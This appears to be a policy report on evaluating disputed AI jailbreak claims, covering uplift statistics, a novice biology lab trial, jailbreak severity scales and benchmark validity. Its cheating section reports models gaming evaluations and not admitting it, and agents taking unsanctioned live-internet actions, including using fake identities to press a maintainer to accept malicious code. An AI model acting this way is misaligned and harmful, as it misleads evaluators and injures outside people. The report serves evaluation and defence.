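In a hypothetical case, a researcher claims that a jailbreak lets a model write working demonstrations of software flaws. The technical body sets 100 tasks and decides in advance that a gain of 10 percentage points over the best freely available alternative would be serious. The model completes 2 tasks with its safeguards intact and 30 when jailbroken. The alternative completes 26.

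Chance affects results like these, because a different set of 100 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. Testers express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated tests. For 30 successes against 26, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the difference) is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points.

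The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 12 points, on either side of the measured difference. The table also includes a second version of the example, in which the jailbroken model completes 60 tasks.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken model (30) and safeguards intact (2) | 28 points | about 19 to 37 |
| Jailbroken model (30) and best alternative (26) | 4 points | about −8 to +16 |
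| Jailbroken model (60) and best alternative (26) | 34 points | about 21 to 47 |

With 30 successes, the test shows that the bypass works but not whether it adds capability. The jailbroken model could be anywhere from 8 points worse than the free alternative to 16 points better, and a 16-point gain would exceed the body's 10-point threshold for a serious gain. With 60 successes, the test shows a serious gain, because even the bottom of the interval is 20 points.

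The body could get a clearer answer by setting more tasks. Suppose the jailbreak really raises the success rate from 26% to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% "power"), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the body needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.36 × 0.64) / 0.10² ≈ 330 tasks per group.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the number to about 560.

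Rejecting a claim also requires a large test. If the success rates stayed at 30% and 26%, the body would need about 430 tasks per group to bring the whole confidence interval below 10 percentage points. Even then, it could conclude only that any gain was probably smaller than 10 points. It should therefore be able to rule a claim confirmed, rejected or unresolved.

These calculations treat each task as a separate piece of evidence. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks provide less evidence than 100 separate tasks, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Every system attempts the same tasks, so the body can compare systems task by task, which usually narrows the interval.

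### A real trial with 153 novices

Running a model on tasks shows what it can do by itself. Many claims are about what people can do with a model, for example that it would let a beginner do an expert's work, and testing those requires human volunteers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the AI alone and people using the AI, since none of these can be worked out from the other two.

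*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to test whether AI models would help novices learn the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers practised on harmless materials.

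An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

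The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many people would complete all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This table gives the differences for each task:

| Task | AI group minus internet group, in percentage points | 95% interval |
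|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Growing cells (core) | 13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| Measuring RNA | 3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these results shows a clear gain, but there were some signs of one. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without. The AI group also got further through the tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose the pooled analysis after seeing how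 few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

Random assignment is the main strength of this design because it made the two groups alike at the start, so AI or chance must explain most of any difference between them. The trial also tested real laboratory work. AI models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but they gave these novices modest help at best. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A technical body that looked only at written tests would probably have overestimated the danger.

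The trial turned out to be too small. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and nobody had to combine the steps into one continuous project. It provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

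The trial also used models from mid-2025. Fable 5 came out almost ten months after the last session, and models have improved greatly in that time. People may also have become better at using them (about 40% of the AI group in the trial never uploaded a picture for a model to examine). A trial with current models could easily give a different result. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers release new models faster than that, so any human trial will have this problem to some degree.

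In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot with volunteers and concluded that trials like this should describe in detail how AI changes people's work and give up on statistical tests. They argue that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step results from the larger trial support part of this, since they showed progress that a count of finished tasks would have missed. But in June 2026 officials did have to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to restrict a model, and both sides could have interpreted a description without numbers in their own way.

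### Why finding no gain does not prove safety

A test that finds no gain may have been too small to detect one, as in the example with 30 successes. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found no significant difference between teams planning biological attacks with and without AI. The study had only 15 teams, so it could have missed a substantial effect.

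If the tasks are so easy that every system completes them, they can also hide the best model's gain over the others. Anthropic's comparison in June had this weakness, because all eight of the other models could produce the exploit demonstration. Tasks that no system can complete are equally uninformative. The body therefore needs tasks with a wide range of difficulty, including some that only the most capable models can do.

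Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could spend months improving a technique that the body tried for a week. Safe tests also differ from real attacks, often in ways that make a model look more dangerous. For example, the practice networks used to test AI hacking often have no human defenders. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators disclose such limits and not present a score as a complete measure of risk. For a contested claim, testers would need to state how long they tried, how skilled they were and what they left out.

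### How the baseline can decide the result

Two honest testers can run the same jailbroken model on the same tasks and reach opposite conclusions if they use different baselines. In the invented example, the jailbroken model scored 28 points higher than the model with its safeguards intact, but only 4 points higher than the best free alternative. Almost any successful jailbreak will look alarming when compared with the safeguarded model. That comparison tests whether the bypass works, but it doesn't measure how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond what is already available for free.

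The two large human studies both used internet search without AI as their baseline. That is reasonable for testing whether AI helps novices at all, but it cannot show whether a particular model adds to the danger when people can already use many others. If the control group in the Amazon study had used a good open-weight model, the gain for radiological weapons might have shrunk or disappeared.

The right baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but the same finding would give an attacker nothing today because every scanner detects it. The body would therefore have to date its findings, because a gain it confirmed in June might be gone by December if someone released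 a strong open-weight model in between.

It is less clear whether the baseline should include other companies' models after someone has jailbroken them. UK AISI had already found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so a capable attacker could presumably have used that model too. Leaving it out would exaggerate what the attacker gains from Fable 5. But if every jailbroken model counts as available, companies could use each other's weak safeguards to excuse their own. Open-weight models don't raise this problem, because nobody can withdraw them. The body could report the gain over the best open-weight model as its main result, and give separate figures for commercial models with and without known jailbreaks.

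The body would also have to put as much effort into testing the alternatives as into testing the disputed model. A government that wanted to justify a restriction could make the disputed model's advantage look large by giving each alternative only one quick attempt. A developer that wanted to avoid a restriction could keep trying the alternatives until one matched the disputed model's result.

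## How could the severity of a vulnerability be scored on a scale both sides accept?

An official cannot judge how urgently to act from measurements alone. In June the government called Amazon's finding a national security threat and Anthropic called it minor, and neither term had an agreed definition. A severity scale would provide definitions that both sides had accepted before a dispute arose. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

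### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it could cause real harm. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reproduces an earlier outline of the axes that helps show what counts as a low or high score.

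| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt on the first or second try |
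| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to a user's hacking ability, and ease of weaponisation measures how little skill with AI models the jailbreak requires. A jailbreak that takes weeks of clever prompting but gets the model to write expert-level attack code would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

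Reviewers add up the four scores, and the total gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless, tutorial-style demonstration of a common database attack is CJS-0.

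If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if they think it understates the danger. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, the developer has no prospect of a fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

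The floor prevents a developer from negotiating a high score down afterwards. But Anthropic's list of reasons for raising a level is open-ended, so a government that wanted a higher one could probably find a reason. A technical body using the scale should have its own reviewers decide whether to raise a level and publish their reasons. It is also unclear whether reviewers can raise a finding whose scoring stopped at zero, and the June dispute might have depended on the answer.

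### How Log4Shell can score high or zero

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the severity level depends on the date. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021 would have provided a large capability gain, but the same finding today is CJS-0 because the gain is zero. Even in 2021, a jailbreak that found only Log4Shell would have scored 0 for breadth, so its total might have been fairly modest. Reviewers would then have had good grounds to raise the level, because a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software is Anthropic's own example of a severe output.

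### Scoring Amazon's finding

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline:

- Universality: does the jailbreak work for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields?
- Depth: does it work for a single answer, a longer conversation, or extended work by an AI agent?
- Unlocks: how dangerous is the material it releases, and could people already get it elsewhere?
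- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it?

Universality is close to breadth on Anthropic's scale, and "unlocks" is close to capability gain. Diffusion covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation. Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart to depth. This is a weakness because much of the June argument was about whether Fable 5 could go beyond proofs of concept to autonomous attack chains. That difference would appear on Anthropic's scale only as a larger capability gain.

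But CNAS assigns no points to its four axes and gives no rule for combining them, so two reviewers could agree on every axis and still disagree about how severe a jailbreak was overall.

Here is how far the public evidence goes on Amazon's finding:

| Axis | What the evidence suggests | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain / unlocks | About zero, if Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is sound | Whether the technique could get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers did |
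| Breadth / universality | It worked on several flaws, but within one kind of task | Whether it works on other offensive tasks |
| Depth | Researchers carried out several steps by hand | Whether it could drive an autonomous attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It began with an everyday request, but needed manual work | The success rate, and how much skill the manual work took |
| Discoverability / diffusion | Low while Amazon kept the details confidential | Who else had found it, and whether a China-linked group had used it |

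If reviewers scored Amazon's finding at zero for capability gain, the first row of Anthropic's scale, it would be rated CJS-0 and the other rows would not matter. If they gave it even one point, the other rows would count, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about discoverability. Amazon was a trusted reporter and kept the technique confidential, which suggests a discoverability score of 0. But its researchers found the technique within days of the model's release, and at least five other companies had called officials with concerns, so it may have been easy to find.

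A bypass can score zero even when the safeguards failed, because the scale measures what attackers gain, not whether the product worked as its developer promised. Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block includes developing exploits, yet in one case Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers code showing how to exploit a flaw. By that list, the bypass was real, but the scale can still rate it as harmless.

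Even so, either scale would have improved the argument in June. Officials and Anthropic could have focused on capability gain, which a laboratory can test, instead of debating whether the jailbreak was "narrow".

### What CVSS shows about human raters

In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which broadly match three of Anthropic's axes. Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software.

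A CVSS reviewer chooses a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can attack the system over a network and whether a user has to do something for the attack to succeed. A fixed formula turns the eight values into a score from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 or higher are rated critical.

CVSS is meant to let different people reach comparable scores, but they often don't. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities. The users disagreed on several metrics, even for the top two flaw types on a standard list of the most dangerous. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. The paper also cites a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings fell into a different severity band from the one in the official US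 database.

Raters' work experience and knowledge of the CVSS documents explained less of the inconsistency than the metrics themselves did. If jailbreak scoring is similar, a technical body would gain more from writing clearer definitions than from hiring reviewers with more experience. Anthropic's draft needs such definitions because judging whether an output "significantly accelerates domain experts" is harder than judging whether a user has to click on something. Before using the scale in a real dispute, the body could give several reviewers the same set of past jailbreaks and publish how often they agreed.

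Another way to reduce disagreement is to score what a system has verifiably done. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) presents a severity scale for AI agents that use software tools. A program applies fixed rules to an agent's logs and assigns a level based on the worst action recorded. When a panel of AI models scored the same logs, their ratings mostly matched the program's, but the models all tended to miss chains of actions that become more serious step by step. A technical body should therefore not treat agreement among its raters as proof that they are right, particularly if the raters are similar AI models.

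CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, but organisations have often used it to decide which flaws to repair first, which also depends on how likely an attack is. Better raters would not solve this problem. IBM's *What is the Log4j vulnerability?* reports that Log4Shell immediately received the maximum score of 10. Yet the US Cyber Safety Review Board later found that attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted from its severity, according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*.

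Security specialists have added several tools to make up for this, which Resilient Cyber describes:

- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. It takes account of matters such as whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed, and it leads to a decision about how to respond.

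The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced CVSS with SSVC as the basis for its repair orders to federal agencies. CVSS is now in its fourth version, but the security firm Assured expects scorers to disagree about how that version treats damage to connected systems.

A jailbreak scale will probably need similar additions. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Still, about 80% of the participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues considered CVSS useful despite knowing its faults. One of them, quoted in FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, described it as flawed but better than any other system tried.

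### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, avoids much of this judgement by measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to find a working jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models in the week of 13 July. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped design, on requests about chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

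| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For cyber requests alone, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost only $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

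Researchers at FAR.AI had to be careful about what counted as a success, because some models now appear to comply while leaving out anything dangerous. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that they checked whether each answer really complied, was relevant to the attacker's goal, and covered the points on a list drawn up for that goal.

Dollar costs are easier to compare than severity levels. A cost of $14,000 is about 240 times a cost of $58, but nobody can say exactly how much worse CJS-3 is than CJS-2. Anyone with the same toolkit could also repeat the measurement. But the cost depends heavily on the toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately left out a more powerful and expensive class of attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but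 such a large difference suggests skilled attackers can do much better than FAR.AI's toolkit.

A result of zero in 1,000 random attempts is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or about one in 330.

Results like these age quickly, and there are already results for newer models. In November, the AI security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons requests at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. Both safeguards therefore look weaker than the single-attempt figures suggest, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

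FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, state-of-the-art protections, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help from the model. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use. Timm and colleagues say that a developer that fails could have prevented the jailbreak with better engineering, but that passing does not show that a model is secure.

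Neither the cost nor the standard measures severity. A $24 jailbreak of a model with no dangerous knowledge is harmless, while a $14,000 one could be well worth the price to a foreign intelligence service if it gave access to Mythos-level hacking. A technical body could use the cost as evidence of how easy a vulnerability is to find, and the standard to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care. In June, both sides tended to conflate these two separate disagreements.

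### Can the four scores be added?

The numbers on each of Anthropic's axes are ordinal, meaning they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are, so adding them can mislead. Wunder and colleagues cite security researchers who make a related criticism of CVSS, arguing that neither evidence nor theory justifies its formula.

Adding the points is reasonable if Anthropic's scale is, as the company describes it, "logarithmic in spirit". If each extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by the same factor, adding points amounts to multiplying the risks, which is the right way to combine factors such as how much an attack gains and how many people can carry it out. This would also explain why zero capability gain needs a special rule, since the risk should then be zero, but adding zero points leaves the points from the other axes in place.

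The defence fails if a point is worth more on some axes than on others. Take two invented jailbreaks. One scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes, and the other scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both total 7. But suppose a point of capability gain really multiplies the risk by five, and a point on any other axis only doubles it. The relative risks are then

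5¹ × 2⁶ = 320 and 5⁴ × 2³ = 5,000,

so the second jailbreak is about 16 times as dangerous as the first, although both have the same total. Nobody knows the true factors. The body should therefore publish all four scores alongside the level, so that officials can see what kind of jailbreak they are dealing with.

The choice of factors matters just as much. The AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreak techniques from 0 to 10, using a weighted sum that rises when a technique works on more companies' models. In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models scores 6.95. If it affected all of them and nothing else changed, it would score 8.4. On Anthropic's scale the score could fall instead, because jailbreaking one model adds little if an attacker can get the same help from every rival model. 0DIN's score suits someone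 who wants to know how widespread a weakness is, but Anthropic's approach makes more sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model.

### Who should own the scale?

Anthropic's scale would probably have supported Anthropic's position in June, because of the zero rule. That does not make the rule wrong. Other parts of the draft work against developers, including the floor and the full marks for any technique that is already public. Amazon, which reported the June finding, is also helping to write the scale, so the drafters' interests differ. But they are mostly companies that sell models, as are the members of the Frontier Model Forum.

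Outside researchers already have trouble because developers judge reports about their own models. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in his experience, developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the vulnerabilities are, decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act.

Resilient Cyber would put an organisation with broader membership in charge of the scale, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation is not neutral, though the project also includes people from government agencies, developers and universities. There is some precedent in CVSS, which a US government advisory council developed and FIRST,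 an association of security teams, now maintains.

The government could also write the scale. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. That would remove the developers' conflict of interest but create another, since the government was a party to the June dispute. A technical body would be better placed if it maintained the scale itself, took comments from both sides, and refused to change the rules for a case already open.

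### When the baseline keeps rising

The hardest objection to scoring a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to existing tools is that each dangerous model someone releases raises the baseline, which makes jailbreaks of all other models look less severe.

This has already begun to happen. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced the first model that could do this, Claude Mythos Preview, only about five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but earlier that month CAISI had rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

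A jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in Fable 5 would have shown a large capability gain in June but possibly none by October, even though attackers as a whole had become more dangerous. The baseline is likely to keep moving, since CSIS cites a UK AISI finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

Small steps cause the same problem. If each of ten successive models is only 10% more capable than the last, no jailbreak will show much gain over the previous model, but the tenth will be about 2.6 times as capable as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Medical device law has a similar weakness, because a manufacturer can compare a new product with one that regulators cleared through an earlier comparison. FAR.AI's standard has the reverse weakness, because it requires only defences that other developers already use. If they all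 neglect a problem, the standard will not require anyone to fix it.

Still, the moving baseline correctly accounts for whether withdrawing a model would reduce harm. If attackers can download GLM-5.3 and do the same damage with it, withdrawing Fable 5 protects almost nobody and deprives defenders of a useful tool. Keeping the baseline fixed at June 2026 would lead officials to restrict models long after the restrictions had stopped working.

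The body could report two figures. The first would measure how much the jailbroken model improves on the best tools available on the day of the test, which would help officials decide whether to restrict it. The second would measure its improvement on a fixed set of tools from a chosen date, and would keep rising as models improved. Officials already classify other hazards in absolute terms. A germ, for example, does not move to a lower biosafety level simply because more laboratories have it. If the first figure was low and the second high, restricting one model would be pointless but the threat would have grown. Officials could then turn to other measures, such as strengthening the systems that attackers are most likely to target, as CNAS suggests.

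## How can a benchmark stay valid when models improve quickly and can cheat?

A severity score depends on capability gain, which a tester can measure only with a benchmark that still separates strong models from weak ones. A benchmark can lose this ability when models reach the top score or test items leak into their training data. The tasks may also not resemble real attacks, and testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. Models sometimes cheat or behave differently during tests.

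### The range that lasted one round

UK AISI measures models' hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no weak route left by the designers for models to find. UK AISI took five months to build it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

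Two of the three OpenAI models that UK AISI tried solved the range every time they completed a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

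UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The result is weaker evidence about real attacks than it may seem. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other limits. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than UK AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

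For a technical body, the bigger problem is that both Astra models now have a perfect score on Zero Energy. If a dispute were about whether GPT-6.2 Astra added anything to GPT-6 Astra, their success rates would show no gain. Yet the newer model completed the task in little more than a third of the time and at about 40% of the cost. The body should therefore record time and cost as well as success. It should also take into account that 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78%.

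### How widespread the problem is

Other cyber tests have also become too easy. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". Saturation means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show improvement. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells AI attack testing, but the UK results show a similar pattern.

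Some tests still have room. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, which asks models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave room to measure stronger models, but they cannot yet separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard tasks than on the Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain some of this, but the results suggest that what people find difficult is a poor guide to what models find difficult. The body would need to base difficulty levels on models' results.

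Leakage is harder to spot than saturation. If a test item, or a discussion of its answer, is in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. According to the software company Anaconda, the model scored about 39% on an internal version made from flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Leakage could account for part of that gap. But the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the model was limited to about 75,000 output tokens (the chunks of text that a model writes) when it scored 39%. To separate these explanations, a tester would need old and new tasks that take human experts equally long.

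### Unrealistic tasks and untapped ability

Many cyber benchmarks use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver hunts for a hidden string of characters. UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks of this kind, in four tiers of difficulty, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that such puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models and poorly represent the monitoring a real defender would do. UK AISI built its cyber ranges for this reason.

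Benchmarks also have validity problems that go well beyond hacking. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half either gave no definition of what they were measuring or used a disputed one, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. In a dispute like the one in June, a developer's lawyers would surely ask for that evidence.

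Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but UK AISI acknowledged that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers tried to remove this doubt by training the model further to make it as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained it on biological threat tasks with web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges, before comparing it with other models.

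This affects the baseline in a jailbreak dispute. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model in the same way, but not a model whose parameters only the developer holds. If the body tested open-weight alternatives only as released, it would underestimate what attackers already have and overestimate what the jailbreak adds.

### Cheating

In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. UK AISI uses the word for any action outside a task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The models had to find a hidden flag by hacking a simulated system. Some searched the internet for the solution, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier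 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the share of runs with an attempt, out of 475 runs for each model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

UK AISI used another AI model to read the record of every run and flag cheating. That monitor can miss cases, so these cheating figures are minimums. They include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Before publishing a capability result, UK AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand, and they believe that no successful cheat has inflated their published capability results.

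Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

A few undetected cheats could decide a case. In the earlier invented example, if four of the jailbroken model's 30 successes were cheats, it would have no lead over the best free alternative. The body should count a cheated task as a failure but describe the cheat separately, because real attackers don't follow rules either. Breaking into the testers' own server demonstrates some hacking skill, unlike looking up the answer.

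Within a week of publishing the study, UK AISI had a much more serious case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

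UK AISI had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access, to match an attacker's conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. UK AISI cannot yet say how far the agent took the scenario to be fictional. This uncertainty makes it hard to use a test to predict what a model will do elsewhere. A model that takes a test for a game may act more recklessly than in ordinary use, and one that recognises a safety test may behave better or try less hard.

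UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter limits on internet access. Zero Energy ran with no internet access, which stops models from looking up answers or reaching outsiders but also removes resources a real attacker would use.

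### Secret tests and open tests

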